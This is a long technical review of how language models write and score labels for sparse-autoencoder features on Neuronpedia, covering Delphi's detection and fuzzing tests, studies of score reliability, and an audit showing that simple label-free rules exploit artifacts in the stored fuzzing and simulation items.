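A typical entry is feature 26411 in the first layer of Pythia-70M, a small model from EleutherAI. Its Neuronpedia page shows the label "the word 'including.'" followed by the method (oai_token-act-pair), the explainer (GPT-4o mini), the account that requested the label (@bot) and the note "No Scores". The page lists the name of the text dataset and the size of the sample further down. A button lets visitors choose another method and explainer and generate a new label.

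Readers can use this record to tell a 2023-style label from a newer one, but they may not be able to reproduce the label from it. The page for np_acts-logits-general links to a fixed version of the code, where anyone can read the exact prompt. The page for oai_token-act-pair links only to the whole repository and lists its settings as the "default prompts from the main branch". Developers can change the main branch, so a researcher may not know which prompt produced an old label. The pages for some older labels also don't show which account requested the label.

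People can still write labels by hand. Under Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, the site may credit these labels to a username and include them in exports to researchers. The terms do not guarantee that anything on the site will work "perfectly or even correctly".

A label has a score only if someone has run a separate test on it. Neuronpedia's older documentation describes scores of up to 100 for some labels, with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 as the scorer. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes a newer test, in which a model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. The score is the average of the model's success rates on active and inactive passages.

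Such scores are rare. Chen found only one SAE with large numbers of stored fuzzing runs, the one for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Of the first 1,200 features in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, only 12 had any. "No Scores" therefore usually means nobody has tested the label, not that it failed. Even a high score may not show that a label is good, because Chen found that simple rules can beat the stored scorers without using the label.

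### Unreviewed entries

Neuronpedia's page for np_acts-logits-general also lists 20 recent labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote all of them for features of a transcoder at layer 5 of Gemma 3 27B. Some look sensible, such as "browser developer tools" for a feature whose excerpt mentions React DevTools. Others appear to have been published without anyone reading them first.

The label for feature 262094 is hundreds of words of unfinished reasoning from the explainer, Gemini. The text lists the feature's top tokens, including "Lookout", "locked" and "DIAG", and includes reminders to write between 3 and 20 words and to find a pattern instead of listing tokens. It then goes through several possible patterns, including a word followed by its completion, with one rejected as too abstract, and ends just after a decision to reconsider. The site stored all of this in the field meant for a short label,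 where a simple length limit would have caught it.

The label for feature 261841 is just "M". Its excerpt is about consensual non-monogamy and contains the abbreviation "CNM", so "M" could accurately describe the token that activates the feature, or it could be the start of an answer that Gemini never finished. The label for feature 261870 is a list of words, from "Shakiness" to "Shakira", even though the instructions that Gemini repeated for feature 262094 included one to avoid such lists.

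The twenty recent entries show that faulty text can pass from an explainer to a public page without a person or a program stopping it, but they can't provide an error rate. They come from one method, one explainer and one layer, and all are near the end of a list of about 262,000 features. Their position may matter, because *SAEVerbalizer* found that features with a clear pattern and an accurate label were more common near the start of the list in another SAE for the same model.

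Other methods produce different kinds of faulty labels. One label on the fuzzing test's list of recently scored labels describes word fragments "split across delimiters" and gives errors in scanning the text as a possible cause. The delimiters were probably the marks that the labelling software had put around the active tokens, in which case the explainer was describing part of its own prompt.

The Neuronpedia page *np_token-act-pair-logits*, which covers a revised version of OpenAI's method, lists labels such as "unclear" and "gibberish/randomness". These are more useful than a confident guess because readers can see that the explainer found no pattern. The feature may still have a pattern that another explainer or a different set of examples would reveal.

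### Where researchers encounter the labels

Researchers looking for features about a topic can search the labels by meaning. The search converts the query and each label into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the closest labels. It compares the query only with the label text, so a mislabeled feature will appear in results for the topic its label describes and be missing from results for its actual topic.

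A label's wording can affect which feature a researcher chooses. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled feature 20580 at layer 0 of GPT-2 small "words related to actions of movement or change", while GPT-4o mini labelled it as words ending in "acing". Either label would be understandable if the feature's examples included "racing", "pacing" and "replacing". But a researcher searching for features about motion would probably find only the GPT-3.5 Turbo label, and might then choose a feature that is just as active on "spacing".

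Labels also appear in attribution graphs. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* credits Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, with connecting these graphs to the site. Lin made the np_max-act-logits labels the default hover text for features in layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders.

Part of his reason was that long labels are hard to read in a crowded diagram. One label shrank from 23 words to "sounds". Lin supported the change with individual examples, not a comparison of scores. He acknowledged that the new method might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though he hadn't found a case. A short default label also hides any disagreement between a feature's labels unless the user opens the feature's page.

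Errors also add up when someone reads a graph as a chain of reasoning. Suppose an explanation depends on six features, and each label has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all six are right is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

so the explanation as a whole would probably contain a wrong label, even though each one is probably right. The 80% is invented for illustration, and errors in real labels may not be independent.

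Researchers can upload their own graphs to Neuronpedia, and its *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* specifies the file format. Every feature in the file must have a field for a label. The file can also record who made the graph and with what software, but the format has no field for the method or explainer that produced each label, or for the label's score. A label copied into the file loses its record of origin, although the file can refer back to Neuronpedia's feature pages.

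Other researchers collect labels with software and may never open a feature's page. Neuronpedia has had a public programming interface since March 2024, and its *API and Exports* also offers complete downloads for some SAEs. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Neuronpedia's labels to study whether features respond to the same content in different languages and scripts. Labels were available for only four layers of the model, so the study was limited to those layers. It then used a Claude model to discard features whose labels described language or surface form instead of meaning.

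That filter suits a study that tests labels, because researchers can check the predictions that follow from a label about meaning. It would be riskier in a study of the model, because researchers would include or exclude features with wrong labels without having looked at the features' activity.

### Checking a label on the same page

Neuronpedia also lets researchers check labels. They can test a feature on new text, steer it, or search by running text through a model to find the most active features, regardless of their labels. Neuronpedia's documentation demonstrates this search with a sentence about *Great Expectations*.

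In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) describes using these tools in April 2025 to look for a feature that detects words starting with "z". He entered some of these words and found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to respond to them. He then tested the feature on 427 English Scrabble words starting with "z", and it was active on all of them.

This is much stronger evidence than a few top examples, and it would have exposed a feature that responded only to "zebra" and "zero". But it tests only for misses, so a feature that was active on every English word would also have passed. The test needs a second list of words, such as "apple" and "pizza", on which the feature should stay inactive. Lin noted that the result did not solve the known problems with features of this kind.

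Testing a feature on new text can't show how it affects the model's output. The tokens most directly promoted by the Pythia feature labelled "the word 'including'" include "ages", "inib" and "iders", which don't suggest that it makes the model write "including". Only steering could show whether it does, as with the "say 8" feature.

Later readers often can't see the results of such checks. According to the site's privacy policy, Neuronpedia doesn't save one-time activation tests, and other people can't browse a user's steering results unless the user shares a link. Someone who finds that a label is wrong can vote, comment or write a better one, but must do so separately. Neither the Llama feature with two labels nor the Pythia feature has any comments.

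## Delphi: scoring labels by detection and fuzzing

Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores use a method from EleutherAI. In July 2024 the group released open-source software that writes labels for SAE features and scores them, and it later named the library Delphi. In its two main tests, detection and fuzzing, the scorer answers yes or no instead of predicting an activation for every token.

### Why EleutherAI looked for an alternative to simulation

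EleutherAI used detection and fuzzing partly because they cost less than simulation. By its measurements, simulation needed about 24,000 prompt tokens to score a label on five passages, while detection or fuzzing needed fewer than 800. Using Llama 3.1 to label and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, less than 1% of the estimate for earlier methods.

Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen, Caden Juang and Nora Belrose gave fuller figures in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by simulation. The simulation figure assumes that the scorer's provider reveals the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. Providers of the leading closed models don't reveal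 them, so those models would have to write out a prediction for every token, which costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

Like Huang and colleagues, the team thought that simulation gave broad labels scores that were too high. Their example is a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it also covers bus stops and stop signs. A simulator that marked "stop" everywhere could still get a high correlation.

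EleutherAI instead treated a label as a classifier, a rule that sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. An SAE feature is at zero on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activity is between off and on. A scorer can therefore capture most of that variation by predicting whether the feature is active, even if it can't predict the exact strength.

### Detection and fuzzing step by step

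For detection, the software runs a large sample of text through the model and the SAE and cuts it into short passages. It sorts the passages that activate the feature into ten equal groups by activation strength, draws five from each group, and adds twenty random passages on which the feature is inactive. The scorer receives the label and five shuffled passages at a time, and outputs 1 or 0 for each passage.

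For fuzzing, the software draws seven activating passages from each of the ten groups and puts brackets around some of their tokens. In five of the seven, it marks the tokens on which the feature is active. In the other two, it marks randomly chosen inactive tokens, about as many as are marked in a typical passage. The scorer has to decide which passages are marked correctly.

For example, a scorer might be given the label "the city of Denver" and the passage "flights to Denver from Boulder". In detection, it decides only whether the passage fits the label, and should answer yes. In fuzzing, it should accept the passage if "Denver" is marked and reject it if "flights" is marked.

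The numbers of positive and negative items are unequal in both tests. In detection, a scorer that answered yes every time would be right on 50 of 70 passages, or 71%, without having read the label. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of item:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{positives judged correctly}}{\text{all positives}} + \frac{\text{negatives judged correctly}}{\text{all negatives}}\right)$$

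The scorer that always answers yes gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. A scorer that is right on 17 of 20 positives and 4 of 5 negatives gets

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{17}{20}+\frac{4}{5}\right) = \frac{0.85+0.80}{2} = 0.825$$

With so few negatives, a single answer on one of them can change the result a lot. If the scorer got one more negative wrong, its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.725, compared with 0.8 if it got one more positive wrong.

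Delphi also has two scores that don't require yes-or-no answers. For the embedding score, a small model converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers, much as Neuronpedia's search does, and the software checks whether the activating passages are closer to the label than the others are. For the surprisal score, a language model predicts the words of each passage twice, once after reading the label and once after reading the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should improve the predictions more for activating passages than for the rest. Both scores are the probability that a random activating passage ranks above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is again the score expected by chance. Another method, intervention scoring, concerns a feature's effect on the output.

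### Agreement with simulation and with people

The ICML paper compared the scores on 800 labels for features of Gemma 2 9B. In a separate test, people rated how well 81 labels fitted individual passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The table shows rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures put the labels in the same order.

| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost for 100,000 features |
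|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | about $50 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |

Fuzzing scores agreed with human ratings somewhat better than simulation scores did, at less than a fifth of the cost, which is good evidence that the cheaper test loses little. However, people judged only whether a label fitted the passages in front of them, and the wording of the top grade suggests that the feature was active in those passages. If so, the ratings would not penalise a label like "the word 'stop'" for also covering text on which the feature is inactive.

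Fuzzing and detection can disagree because they test different parts of a label. One Gemma feature activates on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because almost any English passage contains a verb of that kind. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a marked address but couldn't predict which part of it would activate the feature. Paulo and his colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible.

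Whether people write better labels than machines also depends on the scoring method. Median fuzzing scores were 0.76 for labels by Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.75 for human labels, compared with 0.51 for labels that belonged to other features. Human and machine labels were nearly tied on detection too. But on simulation, the human labels had a median of 0.36 and the two models' labels about 0.30. OpenAI had also found human labels better when it scored them by simulation. EleutherAI pointed out that people don't write labels to score well on fuzzing and detection, so a tie on those tests may hide qualities that a reader would value.

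### How the choice of examples changes a label

Paulo's team usually gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Labels written from the passages with the strongest activations tended to be narrow and precise, while labels written from passages across the whole activation range tended to be broader and were sometimes vague.

For one feature, the strongest examples were about buffers, such as a buffer zone or a chemical that buffers acid, and the explainer described something that separates or protects. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths also included film "buffs" and *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, and the resulting label mentioned both meanings. The new label scored 0.95 on fuzzing, up from 0.80, and 0.93 on detection, up from 0.74. But other passages in the same set contain "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Buffon, which suggests that the feature responds to the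 letters "buff", a simpler description that the label missed despite its high scores.

A second feature showed the opposite. The explainer wrote a label about food and leftovers when given the feature's strongest examples, and that label scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When given examples from the whole range, it wrote a confused label about prepositions, possession and quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

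Labels written from examples across the whole activation range scored slightly better than labels written from the strongest examples, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73. Labels from the strongest examples lost more accuracy on weak activations. Testing them only on the strongest examples hides this loss, and the paper criticises earlier scoring for this reason. Neuronpedia's eleuther_acts_top20 labels may also be less accurate on weak activations.

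The text sample may also contain no examples of a feature, which leaves the explainer nothing to work from. The team used 10 million tokens of web text. When the software processed this sample in pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the 131,000 features in the larger of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. The team released labels for Gemma and Llama SAEs through Neuronpedia, so these choices of text and examples affect what visitors find there.

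### Easy negatives and other pitfalls

Detection was meant to give low scores to broad labels, but its random negatives, like the random passages in OpenAI's scoring, seldom contain near misses. The label "the word 'stop'" could therefore get an excellent detection score even though it is too broad.

The ICML paper acknowledges this problem and suggests taking negatives from passages that activate similar features. It cites earlier findings that a significant share of labels don't distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. According to *Automated Interpretability*, EleutherAI's description of the library, Delphi now has an option for harder tests that searches for inactive passages close in meaning to the activating ones. It can also show some of these passages to the explainer, so that the explainer can rule out labels that are too broad before scoring starts. Because this is optional,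 two detection scores of 0.8 from Delphi may come from tests of very different difficulty.

In the first experiments with fuzzing, the scorer usually recognised correctly marked passages but was very poor at rejecting wrongly marked ones, even though the wrong marks were around random tokens. EleutherAI guessed that the task might be too hard for the models it used. The examples given to the scorer may also have contributed. One worked example in the detection prompt has a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". Its sample answers accept a passage about a tackle and a guard but reject one about a defensive end, which is hard to justify on any reading of the label. A scorer can also succeed without using the label, by relying on other cues in how the test items are constructed.

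EleutherAI also asked a model to write new passages from labels. For many labels, none of the passages activated the feature. The writer model may have been too weak, or the labels may have left out context that the feature needs, like the "don't" before "stop". This is a reason not to treat a good detection score as proof that a label is precise.

### Scoring features without labels

As with simulation, a low detection score could be due to the feature, the label or the scorer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the label to measure the feature more directly. They also questioned whether every understandable feature can be described in a short phrase. By their standard, a feature is interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and tell which passages activate it.

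Their main test is intruder detection. A judge reads five short passages with some tokens highlighted. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. The judge has to pick the odd one out, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

The two researchers judged 56 features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. A third of the features had human scores above 80%, and about one in seven had scores below 30%. So people could recognise most of the features at least partly without anyone describing them in words.

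On the same features, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. The comparison favours the new test, intruder detection, because Claude did the same task as the people, whereas the fuzzing and detection scorers did different tasks and depended on a label. The human judges had also designed the test. The result supports using a language model instead of a human judge for this task, but it is weaker evidence that intruder detection measures interpretability better than fuzzing does.

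In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time. If the features were either on or off and had the same meaning at every strength, it should have done no better than the 20% expected by chance. So for many features, a label based on the strongest examples may not describe the weaker ones. Some weak examples may also differ from the strong ones only in degree, as with a feature for anger that is more active on fury than on annoyance.

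Intruder detection shows only whether a feature's passages have something recognisable in common, not whether its label on Neuronpedia is right. It could still help explain a bad label score. If a feature scores well on intruder detection but badly on detection, it probably has a clear pattern that its label doesn't describe.

### How far the scores repeat

Researchers also compare SAE designs by averaging the label scores of many features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that such scores often fail to show statistically significant differences between designs. The designs may be about equal, or the scores may be too noisy to distinguish them.

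In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the noise. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They computed simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, plus a purity score for how well strong activations pick out passages that express the labelled concept. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The team then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

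- the text collection (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
- the draw of examples (five random draws of ten passages from a feature's top 100)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original or one of three paraphrases)

In a separate experiment they compared three SAE designs.

They measured stability in two ways. The first is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

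$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score from run to run. Suppose two features score 0.9 and 0.5. If a second run gives the same scores, the ICC is 1. If the features swap scores, the average is still 0.7, but their ranking reverses and the estimated ICC is below zero. The team used a convention that rates values under 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

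The second measure is top-k overlap, which compares the lists of the $k$ best-scoring features from two runs. The team divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either, then divided the result by the overlap expected by chance. With 250 features, the expected overlap of two random top-ten lists is about 10/490, or 0.02. Two top-ten lists that share five features have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33, which is about 16 times chance.

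The ICCs for Pythia-160M show how much depends on what changes:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on the wording of a label, but they changed a great deal with the examples drawn. For simulation, the ten highest-scoring features from one set of examples matched the ten from another no more often than chance, so a researcher who used these scores to choose features to study could have got a largely different list by drawing again.

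According to the paper's main text, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M and the SAE design for less than 7%. The appendix gives 50% and 2%. Either pair supports the main conclusion that choices in the scoring procedure mattered more than the SAE design. The shares in the appendix add up to about 100% without counting differences between features, so they give only the relative sizes of the sources included, not their shares of all the variation in the scores.

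For example, all five draws for one feature produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The label is unlikely to have caused the variation in the simulation score, so van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the passages used for scoring did.

Some of the instability may be specific to this study. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. If the draws had been independent for each feature, averages over so many features should have been nearly equal, and two unrelated models should not have followed the same pattern. Something apparently affected all the features in a draw together, perhaps a shared random seed that picked the same positions in every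 feature's list. A shift common to all features would inflate the draw's share of the variance but would not change the features' rankings, so the poor overlap between the top-ten lists is still evidence against the simulation scores. The simulation prompt printed in the paper also calls for one number per passage instead of one per token, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's original method.

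Van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable under every change they tested should also be read with care. Their average fuzzing scores were only between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, compared with medians around 0.76 in the ICML paper. When all features score nearly the same, there is little difference between them for the ICC to detect. The low values may reflect a version of the test that did not work well.

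### Reliability and validity

Van der Ben and colleagues studied reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. A detection test with easy negatives could give the label "the word 'stop'" a high score every time even though the label is too broad, so good reliability can't show that a label is right. Poor reliability does limit what a single score can show, because a score that changes with each draw can't accurately measure a fixed label.

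A low ICC can occur even when the measurement is good. A feature may respond to one kind of text, and its score should then change with the text. One Pythia feature received a label about bacteria and infection on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code, and both could be accurate. Variation due to the draw, the explainer or the wording can't be justified this way, because these are arbitrary choices that leave the feature and the type of text unchanged.

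Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't explain all of the disagreement between text collections, because scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, which they describe as general web text. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since the Pile also contains code, scientific papers and legal documents. A feature for court rulings would have many more examples there than in C4.

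The study tested only one layer of each model and used one scorer, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Its practical advice takes little effort to follow. Before comparing scores, researchers should repeat the test on several draws and check that the ICC is at least 0.5 and that the top-k overlap is at least twice chance. They should also report the text collection, how they chose the examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Neuronpedia's entries record some of these details, but not how much a score would change on another draw.

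## Stored Neuronpedia scores that can be matched without reading the label

A fuzzing score is supposed to measure how well a label fits its feature, so it should be hard to get a good score without the label. Chen tested this in an audit last revised on 1 December 2026, using simple "explanation-free" rules based only on how the software built the test items. On most of the stored runs, these rules scored higher than the language models that were given the label.

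### Leaving out part of the question

The approach is older than feature labels. In natural language inference, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypothesis alone. It was right on 67% of a standard test set called SNLI, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and their writing habits made many of the answers predictable. For example, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never" to contradict a premise.

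Three leading systems scored 85 to 87% on the whole test set but only 69 to 73% on the items that the simple classifier got wrong. The cues had therefore inflated their scores, though the systems could do part of the task without them. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) proposed that, at minimum, the answer should depend on both sentences. The equivalent for feature labels is that a score should depend on the label as well as the passages.

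The SNLI systems could learn the cues because they had trained on many examples that contained them. A language model that scores labels from a prompt usually hasn't trained on Neuronpedia's test items, so it might ignore a cue that a simple rule can use.

### Counting the marks

In fuzzing, a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. For the negatives, Neuronpedia uses passages on which the feature is inactive and marks random tokens in them. Neuronpedia describes the random marks as having "the same proportion" as those in activating passages, which would make the number of marks useless as a clue. But the software counts tokens differently for the two kinds of passage:

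1. In a positive passage, it marks only the tokens whose activation is above a threshold, so weakly active tokens stay unmarked.
2. It then takes the average number of active tokens per positive passage and rounds it up to a whole number, $n$.
3. In every negative passage, it marks $n$ random tokens.

Suppose each positive has one strongly active token, and a quarter of them also have a weakly active one. Each positive gets one mark, but each negative gets two, because the average number of active tokens per positive is 1.25, which rounds up to 2.

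The same thing happened with feature 24047 at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has one label describing actions or instructions and another describing the verb "do". In one of its stored runs (a run is one scorer's test of one label), every positive passage has one mark and every negative passage has two. Answering "yes" to one mark and "no" to two would get all 25 passages right, whichever label was being tested. Chen used a fixed procedure to choose a typical run as the example, and this counting rule's most common result is a perfect score.

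Across 1,001 stored runs on 500 randomly chosen features, the counting rule had an average balanced accuracy of 0.969. The stored scorers, almost all of them Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838. The rule never accepts a negative, because every negative has exactly $n$ marks. Its only mistakes are on positives that happen to have $n$ marks too. There were 613 of these among the roughly 10,000 positives that each of the two models judged, which gives

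$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{613}{10{,}000}+1\right) \approx 0.969$$

The comparison favours the rule, which has to be given $n$. The stored scorers judged five passages at a time, and their prompt did not include $n$. Chen therefore also tried three rules that see only the marks:

| Answer "yes" if | GPT-2, first 500 features | GPT-2, 500 held-out features | Gemma, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| the number of marks is not $n$ (given $n$) | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
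| the passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked one in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| the marks form one unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| the number of marks differs from the most common number in the run | 0.173 | – | 0.442 |
| *Stored language-model scorers* | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

The rule that scored 0.173 fails because a run has about four positives for every negative, so the most common number of marks usually belongs to the positives. Reversing all its answers would raise its score to 0.827. A rule based on the marks can therefore still score badly if it applies them in the wrong direction.

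Chen thought of these three rules after seeing how well counting worked, and rules chosen that way can look better than they are. To address this, Chen fixed the two successful rules in advance and tested them on 500 held-out features of the same SAE, where both again beat the stored scorers. The margin was an average, though, and the rule that scored 0.902 was ahead on 640 runs and behind on 236.

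The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is much more limited, with only 27 runs. The counting rule still does very well there when given $n$, but the best rule without $n$ gets 0.837, which can't be reliably distinguished from the scorers' 0.794. So Chen has shown for only one SAE that the marks alone are enough to beat the stored scorers.

### Position and sequence order

The stored GPT-2 passages have a second cue. Almost all of them are 17 tokens long, with the feature's strongest activation in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scores 0.979. The same rule scores 0.552 on the Gemma runs, because their passages are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere.

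Position also helps with the simulation score. Consider a rule that predicts 1 for the middle token of each passage and 0 for the rest. If the feature is active only on middle tokens, the correlation with the true activations is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all tokens that are middle tokens, and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' activations divided by their mean. Suppose a feature is equally active in the middle of 20 passages and inactive in five others. Then $\pi$ is 1/17 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, so

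$$r = \sqrt{\frac{16/17}{16/17+1/4}} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89$$

Real features are also active on other tokens. The rule averaged 0.72 on 49 real features, while Llama 3.1 8B, which had the labels, averaged 0.39 on the same passages.

OpenAI's 2023 neuron data contain a different cue, which is whether a passage is top-activating or random. OpenAI computed one correlation over all the tokens in a mixture of both kinds of passage, so a prediction can score fairly well by separating the two kinds, without picking out any token within a passage. For example, suppose a neuron's activations are (0, 8, 0, 0) on a top-activating passage and (0, 0, 0, 0) on a random one. Predicting 2 for every token in the top-activating passage and 0 for every token in the random one gives a correlation of 0.38.

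On a sample of 400 neurons, Chen used each passage's true average activation as the prediction for every token in it. This scored 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator had scored 0.160 using the labels. No scorer would have the true averages, but the order of the passages in OpenAI's files gives most of the same information, because the five top passages come first. Predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the others scored 0.227, and it scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 wasn't given this order, so it couldn't have used it.

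A good label can also help a scorer tell the passages apart. The label "the city of Denver" should lead to higher predictions on a passage about Denver than on one about cheese. But a label that gets only the general topic right could earn the same credit. Chen separates the two sources of a simulation score as follows:

$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}}_{\text{within passages}} + \underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta}_{\text{between passages}}$$

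Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between those averages. $\eta^2$ and $\hat\eta^2$ are the shares of the variation in the true and predicted activations, respectively, that lie between passages. If a prediction gives every token in a passage the same number, then $\hat\eta$ is 1, the first term is zero and the score can't exceed $\eta$. The 0.288 is the average of this limit over the 400 neurons.

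### Whether the scorers used the cues

A cue inflates a score only if the scorer follows it, and the evidence that the models that produced the stored scores did so is mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted positives with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than other positives in the same run. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 3.6 points, which could be chance. If these passages were just harder to judge, Llama should have had trouble with them too. Neither model was less likely to accept positives that had $n$ marks, so there is no sign that either was counting marks.

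Chen then removed the cues from the marks by giving each negative the same marks as one of the positives. The counting rule fell to 0.499 and the middle-token rule to 0.494, both at chance. Llama's score, which was 0.861 on the original items, changed by only −0.001. If Llama had relied on the marks to tell positives from negatives, its score should have dropped.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had shown signs of following the position cue, but Google shut it down in June 2026, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B for this test instead. Gemma's score rose by 0.028. This result is less certain because the software could not read the format of a quarter of Gemma's responses.

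In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, mismatched labels got a near-chance fuzzing score. This also suggests that Llama 3.1 70B used the labels, because a scorer that ignored them and counted marks would have done much better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a scorer might reject every passage when the label is irrelevant, which gives exactly 0.5, but still use the marks when the label is vague but plausible.

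Giving the negatives matching marks also leaves the text of the passages unchanged. On average, four of the five passages in a prompt are positives, and they often share a word or topic, so a scorer could reject the odd one out without relying much on the label. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test showed that language models can often do this with no label. Chen's fuzzing rules use only the marks, so they can't show how much a scorer might gain by comparing the passages.

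A scorer trained on the stored passages is more likely to learn such shortcuts, as the SNLI systems did. Chen trained a small model on passages and labels for 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on 100 other features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The model trained with labels fell to 0.193 on newly cut passages without the position cue.

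### Score levels and rankings

If a cue added 0.1 to every score, the scores would all be too high, but their ranking of features, labels or SAEs would stay the same. That would matter to someone who relies on the level of a score, such as by trusting a label because it scored 0.9, but not to someone who only uses average scores to choose the better of two SAEs.

Chen's results cast doubt on the levels of the scores but do not show that any published ranking is wrong. Chen tested the ranking of features with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that answers questions by choosing from fixed options. Jev produced simulation scores for 49 features, both on the stored passages and on new passages without the position cue. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The ranking on the stored passages had a weaker correlation, 0.51, with the scores of the middle-token rule. Under the criterion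 Chen set in advance, these results did not count as evidence that the cue had harmed the ranking.

The test might have missed a real problem. Chen added an artificial position cue to half of the features to see whether the test would detect it. The test found no harm in any of 200 trials, but the cue had barely changed the ranking, so there was little harm to find. How well the test would detect a larger change is still unknown.

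Jev's average score was higher on the stored passages (0.478) than on the new ones (0.331). A follow-up experiment suggests that the cause was passage length rather than the position cue, since the stored passages have 17 tokens and the new ones have 64. When Chen varied length and position separately, shorter passages raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it by 0.006.

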